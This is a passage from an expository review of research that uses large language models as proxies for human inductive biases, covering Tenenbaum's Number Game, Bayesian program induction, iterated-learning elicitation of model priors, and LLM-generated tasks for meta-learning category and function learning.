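# Large language models as models of human inductive biases in abstraction and program learning

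## Inductive biases, programs, and what it means for a model to stand in for people

People learn new words, rules and categories from a handful of examples, which almost always fit more than one generalisation. A child who has heard a parent call a spaniel and a terrier "dog" can't tell from those examples alone that the word includes wolfhounds but not cats. She still gets it roughly right because some generalisations come more readily to her than others. Psychologists and computer scientists use the term inductive bias for whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another that fits the evidence equally well. Gordon and desJardins's survey of the idea in machine learning goes back to a 1980 definition by Tom Mitchell, who counted as bias anything that leads a learner to pick one generalisation rather than another, apart from whether it agrees with the examples.

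Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict what comes next in a document by training on enormous quantities of human text and computer code. In the past few years, some cognitive scientists have started using these models as stand-ins for human inductive biases. Typically they give a model a puzzle with many defensible answers, have it respond by writing a program, and compare the result with what people do on the same puzzle. Different versions of this practice rest on quite different claims about the mind, but all of them draw on older work in which learning a concept means working out which rule or program produced the examples.

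### The Number Game

The standard small example is the Number Game, which the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum described in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999). A hidden program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees one or more numbers that the program accepts and judges which others it would accept.

Suppose a learner has to guess a hidden set of whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the only example is 16. The set might be the even numbers, the powers of two, the squares, the numbers from 10 to 20, or just 16 and 97. There are 2^99 possible sets that contain 16, and the example rules out none of them. Tenenbaum asked eight participants to rate how likely each of 30 test numbers was to belong to the set. After seeing only 16, they gave vague and fairly even ratings, with 8 a little likelier than 9, and 17 likelier than 87. After seeing 16,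 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two close to certain and everything else close to impossible. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they gave ratings that fell gradually on either side of the examples.

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate such judgements. Write $h$ for a hypothesis about the hidden set and $X$ for the examples:

$$P(h \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

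$P(h)$ is the prior, the probability the learner gives a hypothesis before seeing any examples, and it expresses the learner's inductive bias. $P(X \mid h)$ is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these particular examples if the hypothesis is true. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the examples. The denominator only makes the posteriors add up to 1. It cancels when one compares two hypotheses, so the ratio of their posteriors is the ratio of their priors times the ratio of their likelihoods.

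For the likelihood, Tenenbaum assumed that the examples are drawn at random from the hidden set. If the set has $|h|$ members, each has probability $1/|h|$ of being drawn, and $n$ examples together have probability $(1/|h|)^n$, or zero if any of them falls outside the set. Up to 100, "powers of two" has six members (2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64) and "even numbers" has fifty. The number 16 therefore has probability 1/6 under the first and 1/50 under the second, a ratio of about 8.3 to 1 in favour of powers of two. Each further example that fits both multiplies the ratio by 8.3 again. Tenenbaum called this the size principle. Intuitively, four powers of two in a row would be an odd coincidence if the program accepted every even number.

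A learner might have a prior that favours "even numbers" over "powers of two" by 10 to 1. The figure is invented, but evenness may well come to mind much sooner for some people.

| Examples seen | Likelihood ratio for "powers of two" | Posterior odds with the 10 to 1 prior |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 for "even numbers" |
| 16, 8 | 69 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 for "powers of two" |
| 16, 8, 2 | 580 to 1 | 58 to 1 for "powers of two" |
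| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 4,800 to 1 | 480 to 1 for "powers of two" |

After one example, the prior determines the answer. After four, a learner with this prior and a learner with no preference between the two hypotheses hold nearly the same beliefs. Experiments on inductive bias use few examples because learners with quite different priors become hard to tell apart when they see more.

The prior always has some influence, though. The hypothesis that the program accepts only 2, 8, 16 and 64 has four members, while "powers of two" has six, so the smaller set's likelihood is higher by a factor of $(6/4)^4$, or about 5. A learner who relied only on the size principle would always conclude that the concept consists of exactly the examples so far. People don't, and the Bayesian account attributes this to the very low prior probability of such sets.

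The model predicts whether a new number belongs by adding up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that contain it. Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an interactive teaching page, does this with 34 mathematical rules and 5,050 intervals. After seeing only 16, it gives "powers of 4" a posterior of 0.33 because that set has only three members, "powers of 2" 0.16, and "squares" and "ending in 6" 0.10 each. The predicted probability is 0.74 for 64, which belongs to several of the leading sets, and 0.15 for 17, which belongs only to intervals. Predictions are graded at this stage because many hypotheses share the probability. They become nearly all-or-none once one hypothesis dominates, as people's ratings did.

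Researchers usually report how well such a model fits human answers as R², the share of the variation in those answers that its predictions account for, from 0 to 1. They should compare it with the noise ceiling, the best fit any model could reach given how much people differ and how few took part. Tenenbaum's model reached an R² of 0.91. A version without the size principle reached 0.74, and one that kept the size principle but used only the single most likely set reached 0.47.

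Eight participants is a small sample, and later data complicate the picture a little. Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi collected 272,700 responses to the game. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes AI agents searching for a better account of those responses. The model they arrived at is still Bayesian, but it gives each example less weight than an ideal Bayesian would. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used the same data to measure how far each model's predictions were from people's, on a scale where 0 means identical. Tenenbaum's model scored 0.36 with its usual settings and 0.30 with the best ones, and a variant that ignored the size of the sets scored 0.33, which is hardly different. People do narrow their guesses as they see more examples, but probably less steeply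 than the 8.3 to 1 per example in the table.

### Hypotheses as programs

Tenenbaum listed 5,083 hypotheses in advance, most of them intervals. A fixed list suits a game about numbers up to 100, but people also learn concepts that nobody has listed, so a theory of learning needs a way to generate unlimited hypotheses. Programs provide one. "Even numbers" becomes a test of whether a number leaves no remainder when divided by 2, and a few such operations combine into indefinitely many other tests. Program synthesis, the search for a program that produces given outputs or fits given examples, then becomes a model of concept learning.

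Researchers usually search for programs in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language with building blocks chosen for one kind of task. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, used a DSL for drawing patterns of red tiles on a four-by-four grid. It has a pointer and six commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, lift the pen, lower the pen, and "fork", which saves the pointer's position, runs some steps and then returns the pointer there.

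A language like this also supplies a prior. The description length of a pattern or concept is the size of the shortest program for it, and a learner who favours simplicity can halve a program's probability for every extra bit of length. The prior and the evidence can then both be measured in bits. A prior of 10 to 1 for "even numbers" amounts to a program 3.3 bits shorter than the one for "powers of two", and each example is worth 3.1 bits to "powers of two". One example is therefore not quite enough to overcome the prior, but two are, as in the table. The same calculation applies to contrived hypotheses. "Powers of two except 32" gains about one bit over "powers of two" from the four examples because it has five members instead of six, but its program has to spell out the exception, which takes a good deal more than one bit in any ordinary language.

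How short a hypothesis is depends on the language it is written in. In a DSL with a single command for "power of two except 32", that contrived hypothesis would be the short one. Choosing the building blocks therefore amounts to choosing an inductive bias, and a psychologist who models people this way has to ask which building blocks people have. According to the probabilistic language of thought, people learn concepts by Bayesian inference over expressions built from a fixed set of mental primitives. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) introduces the theory with the example of LIFT, an idea that might combine the primitives CAUSE, GO and UP.

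The primitives need not be the only units a learner works with. In library learning, the learner saves pieces of past programs as named parts so that later programs become shorter. Each saved part is a helper, worth roughly its size times the number of places it turns up. Suppose the four steps that draw a corner appear in five programs. Written out every time they take 20 steps. Stored once and called by name, they take 4 for the stored copy and 5 for the calls, so 9. The best-known system of this kind, which *DreamCoder* (2020) introduced, alternates between solving tasks with its current language and adding fragments that its solutions have in common. The quantity it tries to make small, in the form given in *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), is

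$$L(\text{library}) + \sum_i L(\text{program}_i \mid \text{library})$$

The first term stops the learner from saving everything, since each helper adds to the library's own length.

Kumar and colleagues found some evidence that people compress in a similar way. To elicit human priors over the grids, they showed a participant a grid with one tile covered and had them guess its colour, assuming that a very simple rule had generated the grid. The next participant received the result with a different tile covered, and this continued down a long chain until the grids that kept appearing were the ones people expect. Other participants described the 500 most common grids in words, and DreamCoder wrote programs for them. Grids that people described briefly also tended to have short programs when DreamCoder could save helpers, but the correlation was not significant when it had only the six basic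 commands. The evidence is a correlation on very small grids, which the chain had already selected for being natural to people. Still, it links the length of people's descriptions more closely to the length of programs with helpers than to the length of programs without them.

The broader case that human learning resembles inference over programs rests on tasks where people have to find a procedure. Rule and colleagues tested 389 people on 100 list functions, hidden rules that turn one list of numbers into another. One rule turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], and nearly everyone found it within three examples. Another turns [1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1] into [8, 7, 1, 4, 5, 1] by outputting the third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements. About half the participants never found it. A model that searches for programs, and whose language also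 includes steps for revising a program, fitted the human results better than the rival models did. It also needed orders of magnitude less search, an amount compatible with conservative estimates of how much thinking people have time for.

Rule and colleagues chose primitives that suit lists and do not claim that people have no others. Restricting the primitives to one domain is the weak point of the approach. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so a DSL has to be small to be searchable, and a small DSL leaves some concepts out. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Kevin Ellis (2023) showed 16 people sets of coloured shapes in which the hidden concept was "the majority colour" or "the least common colour". The participants learned both concepts quickly. A Bayesian program learner with 28 hand-picked logical primitives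 could learn neither, because its language could not express them.

### How a language model writes a program

A general-purpose programming language such as Python can express nearly anything, but nobody can search all its programs, and it comes with no obvious prior over them. Language models offer a way around both difficulties. The researcher prompts the model with the examples and asks for a program. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol), and software samples one according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the process repeats until software samples an end marker. Repeating the whole procedure yields different programs, some often and some hardly ever.

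*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) explains that the probability of a program is the product of its token probabilities. A program of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half, comes up about once in a million draws. This corresponds to a description length of 20 bits, so a language model can serve the same purpose as the DSL above. Unlike the DSL, though, the model may assign fewer bits to a long stretch of conventional code than to a short, unusual one, because it can predict conventional code easily.

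The researcher then runs the programs, which for the Number Game means testing each one on every number from 1 to 100 to see which it accepts. Some programs never finish, so Chan and Cotterell impose a time limit. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing, so they group programs that agree on a finite sample of inputs. Comparisons with people need this grouping because a participant's answers reveal only the set of numbers, not how the rule is written. A test for a zero remainder after dividing by 2 and a list of the even numbers up to 100 pick out the same set, but the model gives them different probabilities. The comparison should therefore use the total probability of all the ways of writing "even numbers". Because the prompt already contains the examples, the sampled programs reflect both the model's prior and its response to the evidence, and separating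 the two takes extra work.

LLMs' preferences may resemble human ones because people wrote the training data. People have names for even numbers and squares but not for "powers of two except 32", and their code often tests for evenness. Ellis describes natural language as a vast reservoir of human concepts that can usefully approximate the language of thought, even if people do not think in words. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, hold that pretraining on human language encodes certain human priors.

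There are also reasons to doubt that a language model can stand in for people. Text records what people chose to write for others, which may differ from what they silently guess after one example, and programmers write code to be correct and readable. After pretraining on text, developers also train their models further to make them helpful and accurate. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on answers from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. In almost every direct comparison, the base model, trained only to predict text, predicted the human answers better than the assistant made from it. The differences were small on average, but in one family of models they grew with each generation.

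### Three claims behind the word "proxy"

Researchers who use a language model as a proxy for people may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

Some researchers who use a language model to stand in for people mean that the pretrained model's own choices match people's. "Pretrained" here means that the researchers used the model as its developer released it, with no extra training. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write programs that reproduce geometric patterns, and treated the helpers it created as "a proxy for abstractions driven by inductive biases". If GPT-5.2's biases don't match people's, we can learn about GPT-5.2 from a gap between its helpers and people's, but not much about human inductive bias. The assumption that a model's biases match people's has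 failed at least once, in the Number Game. Bazigaran and Sohn gave 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. After a single example, it accepted little beyond that number, while people extended the concept both to neighbouring numbers and to sets such as the multiples of 5. With four examples, its answers fit Tenenbaum's model about as closely as people's did. The other models they tried generalised even less systematically. But o1-mini had been through the kind of further training that Binz and colleagues found harmful, so the result does not show how a base model would have done.

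A more modest claim is that the language model supplies good candidate hypotheses to a larger model of the mind. It serves as the proposal distribution, and a separate prior and likelihood weigh its guesses. Ellis calls a language model a "reasonable surrogate" for whatever process brings ideas to mind in people, but adds that its inner workings might differ greatly from the human ones. On this view, the model has to generate the hypotheses people entertain within a plausible number of tries, but its top answer need not match theirs. Ellis's results on concepts about coloured shapes support this claim better than the stronger one. GPT-4 alone fitted people's answers poorly, while a Bayesian model using hypotheses from GPT-4 accounted for 81% of the variation in them.

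The remaining claim is that a model fine-tuned on human answers, meaning trained further on them, predicts new human answers. An early paper, *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, reported that models fine-tuned on psychology experiments could outperform traditional cognitive models in two areas of decision-making. Marcel Binz and colleagues later made Centaur by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, on a large collection of experiments. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Centaur beat specialised cognitive models at predicting participants it had not trained on. Binz and colleagues later found that it also improved on its base model in tasks that were new to it, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. These results are weak evidence that the original model had human preferences, because the human answers were added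 in fine-tuning. They can support the claim that the fine-tuned model has learned something that carries over to other people and other tasks. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, would still want to know more before counting such a model as an explanation. They reserve the phrase "behavioral proxies" for models that reproduce what people do without identifying how they do it.

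Single studies often mix these claims. The Bayesian model that reached 81% drew its hypotheses from GPT-4 but weighted them with a prior that Ellis had fitted to human judgements, and the fitting was critical on those concepts. The 81% therefore reflects both GPT-4's proposals and the fitted prior, and does not directly measure GPT-4's own bias towards particular concepts.

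## The view that pretrained models have absorbed human priors

Using a language model's output as evidence about people relies on an argument about training. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to pick up on whatever influenced the writer's choice of that word. When a programmer looks at four test cases and writes one of the many functions that fit them, her function is, in Bayesian terms, a draw from her posterior. Public code contains many such draws, and so does prose, since writers often generalize from a few instances. A model that predicted all this text well would, given four new test cases, produce the functions programmers tend to write, in roughly the proportions in which they write them.

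If the argument is right, psychologists no longer have to defend a choice of DSL for each task. Hernandez Cano and colleagues rely on the argument when they use GPT-5.2's helpers in place of people's. It also predicts that a language model's priors in a domain should be similar to people's, when people's priors are measured without a language model.

### Descriptions and programs as stores of human bias

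An early experimental version of the idea came from the 2022 study of tile patterns, in which Kumar and colleagues described language and programs as repositories of human priors. They tried to transfer these priors to a neural network by meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks to get better at learning new ones. The task was a guessing game on their four-by-four grids. All the tiles start covered except one red one, and the player uncovers them one at a time, trying to find every red tile while uncovering as few white ones as possible. A player who expects lines and squares will do well on grids that contain them. The score was the number of white tiles uncovered, compared with 1,000 runs of a simple rule that uncovers random neighbours of the red tiles already found.

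General skill at the game could be mistaken for a human bias, so the researchers also needed control grids that had similar statistics but were not shaped by people. They trained a small network to predict the colour of a covered tile in the human-made grids, with more than 99% accuracy. They then generated the controls by using the network in place of participants in the same kind of chain that had produced the human-made grids. The controls had a similar number of red tiles (7.4 on average, compared with 8.4 in the human-made grids). People did better on the human-made grids, while the meta-learning agent did better on the controls, even though it had trained only on human-made grids.

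The researchers then trained the agent to also predict a list of numbers representing the hidden grid as it played. In one version, the numbers encoded people's written descriptions of the grid. In another, they encoded machine-written descriptions that only listed the position of each red tile. In two others, they came from the network that guides DreamCoder's search for programs, either with or without saved helper functions. In the last version, the agent predicted the grid itself.

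| What the agent also learned to predict | Performance on human-made grids compared with control grids |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Worse (p < 0.0001) |
| The grid itself | No significant difference (p = 0.252) |
| Machine-written lists of tile positions | Worse (p = 0.0016) |
| People's descriptions | Better (p < 0.0001) |
| Programs without helpers | Slightly better, not significant (p = 0.11) |
| Programs with helpers | Better (p < 0.0001) |

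Training on people's descriptions also made the agent worse at the control grids than it was without the extra task (p = 0.021). This is the most interesting result in the study, but also one of the less certain. Even if an extra training signal improved any agent's play, that wouldn't explain why this agent got worse at exactly the grids that people find hard.

The score shows which grids an agent does well on, but not whether it uncovers the same tiles as people in the same order. More importantly, the agent was a new network with no previous training, so the experiment instilled a bias and did not test whether a pretrained model already had one. A pretrained language model, RoBERTa, did convert the descriptions into numbers, but it converted both the human and the machine-written ones, and only the human ones produced the human pattern. The bias therefore probably came from the sentences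 people wrote about these particular grids. The study supports half of the argument, that human descriptions carry human biases in a form a network can pick up, but it does not test whether a model picks up the same biases from billions of sentences about other things.

### A language model as the source of mental maps

Marta Kryven and colleagues (2025) propose that a cognitive map, a person's internal model of a space, can be a program that generates the layout rather than a copy of it. They use GPT-4 to write the programs, assuming that it has implicitly learned human priors from a vast body of human data.

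Their model has GPT-4 write programs that rebuild a maze from repeated fragments. It then ranks the programs by a score that favors shorter programs and closer matches to the real grid. Finally, a planner works out one plan for each fragment and reuses it wherever the fragment recurs. In an invented example, someone has to check three corners in each of four identical rooms. The twelve corners can be visited in about 479 million orders, but a planner that settles the order within one room (6 possibilities) and then the order of the rooms (24) has only 30 possibilities to consider.

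The researchers compared the choices of 30 participants in 20 mazes with the predictions of this planner and of two alternatives that did not use the repeated structure. Any sensible planner gets most steps in a maze right, so the comparison focused on "discriminating decisions", where the planners predict different moves. The planner that reused plans predicted people's choices better than either alternative. *Planning with Generative Cognitive Maps* describes a very similar framework, GenPlan, which also infers the structure of a map and reuses plans. It aligned closely with human behaviour too, and used less computation than planning without reuse.

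It is hard to say how much of this success is due to GPT-4. The rival planners had no fragments, so their worse performance supports planning by fragments, wherever the fragments come from. The researchers also tried no source of programs other than GPT-4. Among programs that rebuild a maze exactly, the score favours the shortest, and a blind search through a small DSL would find the same program if it ran for long enough. GPT-4's own biases would then affect the predictions only where it failed to propose the shortest program or where several programs scored about the same. GPT-4 may divide up a space the way people do, or it may just find short programs quickly. To find out, one could keep the score and the planner and replace GPT-4's programs with ones from an exhaustive search, or with ones based on participants' own descriptions of the mazes.

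### Reading a prior off a chain of answers

A more direct test must measure the model's prior separately from the evidence in the prompt. Psychologists had the same problem with people, and one of their solutions is iterated learning. A participant sees some evidence and states a hypothesis. The experimenter generates new evidence from that hypothesis and shows it to the next participant, and the process repeats. After enough steps, the answers reflect the participants' prior and no longer depend on the initial evidence.

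Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, give the conditions for this. All the learners must share a prior $p(h)$ and a likelihood $p(d \mid h)$, and each must answer by drawing a hypothesis at random from the posterior. Suppose the hypotheses at some step already follow the prior. Evidence generated from them then has the distribution $p(d)$, the overall probability that the learners give to each piece of evidence. The next hypothesis, $h'$, has the distribution

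$$\sum_d p(h' \mid d)\,p(d) = \sum_d p(h', d) = p(h')$$

which is the prior again. Once the answers follow the prior, they go on following it. And if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, the chain gets there from any starting point.

An invented example shows how quickly a chain can converge to the learner's prior. A learner believes that 80% of trick coins favour heads, landing heads three times in four, and that the rest land heads one time in four. At each step the learner sees one flip and names the kind of coin it came from by sampling from the posterior. The next flip then comes from a coin of that kind. The posterior probability of a heads-favouring coin is 0.92 after heads and 0.57 after tails. If the chain starts with a tails-favouring coin, the probability that the learner answers "heads-favouring" is 0.66 at the first step, 0.78 at the second and 0.80 at the third.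 If it starts with a heads-favouring coin, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.81 and 0.80, so both chains match the prior to two decimal places by the third step.

Zhu and Griffiths ran such chains with GPT-4. To find its prior for men's lifespans, they told it a man's current age and asked it to predict the age he would live to. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction and put it into a fresh prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question. The questions came from earlier experiments on people and covered the strength of causes, the bias of a coin, and six everyday quantities, including film grosses, poem lengths and cake baking times.

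For all six quantities, the most common value in GPT-4's answers matched people's, though Zhu and Griffiths had to judge this by eye because the human results were available only as published charts. They also tested whether the priors they had recovered could predict GPT-4's answers to other questions. When GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein switches a gene on, a Bayesian model's predictions correlated with its judgements at 0.86 using the recovered prior and 0.85 using a flat prior. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the flat prior gave a slightly smaller typical error. So the recovered priors describe GPT-4 a little better than a flat prior does, at least on this task.

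The clearest mismatch between GPT-4 and people came from the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned because they apply modern expectations about lifespan to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's predictions were more accurate. The argument about training should lead us to expect this, because GPT-4 learned from text that includes the work of people who had looked the answer up, and predicting writing about Egypt well requires the real figures. Learning from what people have written can therefore make a model a worse stand-in for someone who has to guess.

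Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a learner with no prior would produce the same pattern on coin flips that had made GPT-4 seem to match people well. GPT-4 saw the results of 10 flips and predicted the number of heads in the next 100, and that prediction set the chance of heads for the next 10 flips. Over the steps, its predictions piled up near 0% and 100% heads, as people's had in earlier chains. A learner that just scales up what it sees, predicting 30 heads in 100 after seeing 3 in 10, would also end up at these extremes. Its count of heads varies by chance until it reaches 0 or 10, and then stays there because every later flip lands the same way. The count doesn't change on average, so 30% of the chains that start from 3 heads end at all heads and 70% at all tails. Those percentages come from the experimenter's choice of starting point. The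 same arithmetic holds for people who repeat the proportion they have just seen.

The proof that the chain settles on the prior fails here because the learner doesn't sample from a posterior. Cui and Yu suggest checking whether chains started from different values end up in the same place, and they tried this on six models. For coins, GPT-4o mini failed the check, and the share of its chains ending at all heads followed the starting value almost exactly as the arithmetic predicts. GPT-4o ended up at all heads wherever it started, apparently because it almost never answered "0". Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, did the opposite. Llama 3.1 70B and two Claude models gave stable results that differed from the human ones. The Claude models' answers clustered around one half, and Llama's leaned towards few heads. For life expectancy, all six models converged on much the same distribution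 from every starting point.

Passing the check isn't quite enough either. In the trick-coin example, a learner who always names the likelier kind of coin answers "heads-favouring" after every flip, wherever the chain starts. The result is stable, but it suggests a prior of 1 when the true one is 0.8. Cui and Yu grant that a learner who doesn't sample can be stable, and take stability as a sign that some prior influences the answers. That seems fair for lifespans, but the claim needed here is stronger: that the shape of the distribution can be read as the model's prior and compared with a human one.

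The coin chains are also a reason to be cautious about matches between curves in general. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that iterated learning in language models fitted a curve from earlier work on people with an R² of 0.94, and suggests that the models and people share a bias towards simplicity. They may, but two learners can follow the same curve for different reasons.

### Patterns, colours and pictures

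The chain experiment closest to abstraction is by Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*. They had 348 people, and separately GPT-4, pass on seven-by-seven patterns of red and white tiles. There were two conditions, each with 100 chains of ten steps. In the visual condition, each person looked at a pattern for five seconds and then reproduced it from memory. In the other, one person described the pattern in words and the next drew a pattern from the description. If someone has the same prior over patterns whether they are presented as pictures or as words, passing them through language should not affect where the chain ends up.

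People's patterns were clearly simpler when they had passed through words, and the most common were things like stripes, squares and checkerboards. The effect on GPT-4 was smaller. Its patterns were easy to put into words in both conditions, but they were more complex than people's on all three of the researchers' complexity measures. The researchers infer that GPT-4 relies on language-like representations even when it deals with pictures. If so, its bias has more to do with how people talk about patterns than with how they see and remember them, as one would expect of a prior learned from text.

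The comparison wasn't quite equal, though. People reproduced the patterns from memory, while GPT-4 copied them from a table of ones and zeros that was still available to it. GPT-4's patterns nevertheless changed more from step to step, and it may have misread some of the tiles. Copying mistakes would also make the patterns look more complex, and would reveal little about which patterns GPT-4 favours.

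The match with people was even poorer for colour. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, tried four ways of finding out which colours GPT-4 associates with chocolate, lemons, strawberries, grass, eggshells and lavender. In the most successful one, GPT-4 repeatedly chose the better of two colours, and its choice was then compared with a new colour. The distance between GPT-4's colour distribution and people's was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every method and object, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Part of this distance is probably an artefact, because each chain had only 500 answers spread over 1,800 cells of colour space, and two such samples from the same person would also differ. GPT-4 also read each colour as three numbers, whereas people saw it.

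*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) applies a similar procedure to images, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL. The model saw two generated images that differed in one adjustable feature, such as eyeglasses or a smile, and chose the one that better fitted a word like "trustworthy" or "cheap". There were no human participants, so the experiment can't show whether any of the models matches people. But if all four had absorbed the same human prior, they should resemble each other. They agreed fairly well about which features make a photograph look authentic or manipulated, with typical rank correlations between pairs of models from 0.42 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. They hardly agreed about what makes art look beautiful, cheap or experimental, with correlations from 0.07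 to 0.30. People may well disagree about art too, but psychologists who used different models as stand-ins for people would still infer different "human" priors.

### Training a learner on tasks that a language model writes

All these tests take the model's answers as a guide to human answers. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2024) instead has a language model write typical learning problems, then trains a separate, much smaller network to solve them. The approach is based on ecological rationality, the theory that people's ways of learning are adapted to the problems they meet in everyday life. On this theory, human priors reflect the statistics of the environment, and a model trained on a great deal of text might have learned those statistics even if it doesn't behave like a person.

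The researchers first prompted Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, for the names of features and categories, such as sodium, fat and protein content for deciding whether a food is healthy. They then prompted it to fill in numbers for a list of such foods and label each one. They trained a small network on about 10,000 problems of this kind, having it predict each item's label after seeing the earlier items with their correct labels. After training, they froze the network's weights. It could still learn a new category from the examples in a sequence, roughly as an ideal Bayesian learner would if its prior were the problems Claude 2 had written. They call the network ERMI, for ecologically rational meta-learned inference.

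One test of ERMI used a classic experiment in which people sort eight objects into two groups. The objects differ in shape, size and colour, and there are six types of rule. In Type 1 a single feature decides the group, in Type 2 a combination of two features does, Types 3 to 5 use a rule with exceptions, and in Type 6 people have to memorise every object. People find Type 1 easiest and Type 6 hardest, and make fewer errors on Type 2 than on Types 3 to 5. ERMI's learning curves were close to people's, with a mean squared error of 0.03. An identical network trained on artificial problems, in which a weighted sum of the features decides the group, had an error of 0.26.

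The maze study lacks this comparison. The network stayed the same and only the source of the problems changed, so the improvement must come from something in Claude 2's problems. ERMI's lead over older psychological models is less impressive. In a repeat of the experiment, the researchers estimated which of eight models best described each participant. ERMI came out best for 43% of participants and a 1991 Bayesian model of categorisation for 41%, a difference well within the margin of error.

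Claude 2 also did the sorting task itself, but it was a poor model of people. It learned most of the rules almost perfectly within three blocks of trials, and Type 2 was harder for it than Types 3, 4 and 5, whereas people find Type 2 easier. Its error rates were further from people's than ERMI's were (a mean squared error of 0.18 against 0.05), and ERMI also predicted individual choices better, both in this experiment and in a second one. Although Claude 2 was a good source of problems, a researcher who had looked only at its answers would have concluded that it contained little information about human category learning.

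*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 15 experiments and to other kinds of learning, including function learning, where people learn how one quantity depends on another. People learn rising straight lines faster than falling ones or curves, and when they extrapolate they tend towards lines that pass near zero. About 75% of the relationships that Claude 2 generated were linear, mostly with positive slopes and intercepts near zero. A network trained on them showed the same preferences as people. When participants drew the curve that they thought had produced a set of points, this network's predictions were closer to their drawings than those of a network trained on hand-made functions. Within the range of the points, its squared error was 0.017, compared with 0.026 for the other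 network. Where participants had to extrapolate, the errors were 0.022 and 0.042.

It is less clear than the theory suggests whether these results reflect the world or people's ideas of it. When Claude 2 makes up figures for calories and body weight, the upward trend could reflect what happens to bodies or what writers tend to say about diets. Jagadish and colleagues found that many statistics of the generated problems were similar to those of real datasets. But they compared the functions with only 60 real problems and the categories with 28, all from machine-learning collections, which are not records of daily life. They also acknowledge that the generated problems may already contain human limitations, because people produced the text behind them. If so, some of ERMI's resemblance to people comes from human bias in the training data, which weakens the case for pure adaptation to the environment.

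ERMI also learns faster than people. In one of the 2024 experiments, it needed two blocks of trials to generalise to new items the way people do, whereas people needed 16 or more. The problems that Claude 2 wrote had a Western, especially American, slant, so showing that ERMI fits participants from elsewhere well would need separate evidence.

Language models used directly also fitted people worse than ERMI did in the 2025 experiments. Jagadish and colleagues add that even a close fit would not have given them an explanation, because it is hard to work out which part of a language model's enormous training data produced it. With a set of invented problems, a researcher can at least count how many are linear, generate a new set with fewer linear ones, retrain the network and see whether it still learns as people do.

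## The view that a language model supplies hypotheses and Bayesian inference does the rest

When researchers used a language model's answers directly, as they did with GPT-4's colours and Claude 2's sorting of objects, the answers were often unlike people's. Some cognitive scientists instead use the model only to suggest hypotheses, which they then weight using Bayes' rule.

Ellis worked out the fullest version of this idea in 2023, aiming to avoid an enormous search while still letting a learner consider any concept that English can express. People learn all sorts of concepts from a few examples in seconds or minutes, so they can't be searching much. On this account, they consider a modest number of good guesses and judge them carefully.

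### From examples to a prediction

Suppose a player of the Number Game has seen the number 16. Ellis gives this example to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and has it finish a line that begins "The number is". Each completion is a concept in English, such as "a power of 2", and repeated sampling gives up to about a hundred concepts. The prompt also contains four sample concepts, including the even numbers and the numbers from 30 to 45. These come from the instructions that the human participants had read, so Codex had no hints that people lacked.

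Codex then translates each English concept into a short Python function, and running the function on every number from 1 to 100 shows which ones belong. If the concept $C$ has $|C|$ members, the likelihood of an example $X$ is

$$p(X \mid C) = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[X \in C]}{|C|} + \epsilon\,\frac{1}{100}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[X \in C]$ is 1 if the example belongs to the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is Tenenbaum's size principle. The second allows for a small chance, $\epsilon$, that the example is just a random number. Multiplying the likelihoods of all $K$ examples by the prior gives the posterior, up to a constant:

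$$p(C \mid X_{1:K}) \propto p(C) \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(X_k \mid C)$$

Nobody can add this up over every concept that English can express, so the calculation uses only the concepts that Codex proposed. The predicted probability that a new number $x$ belongs is

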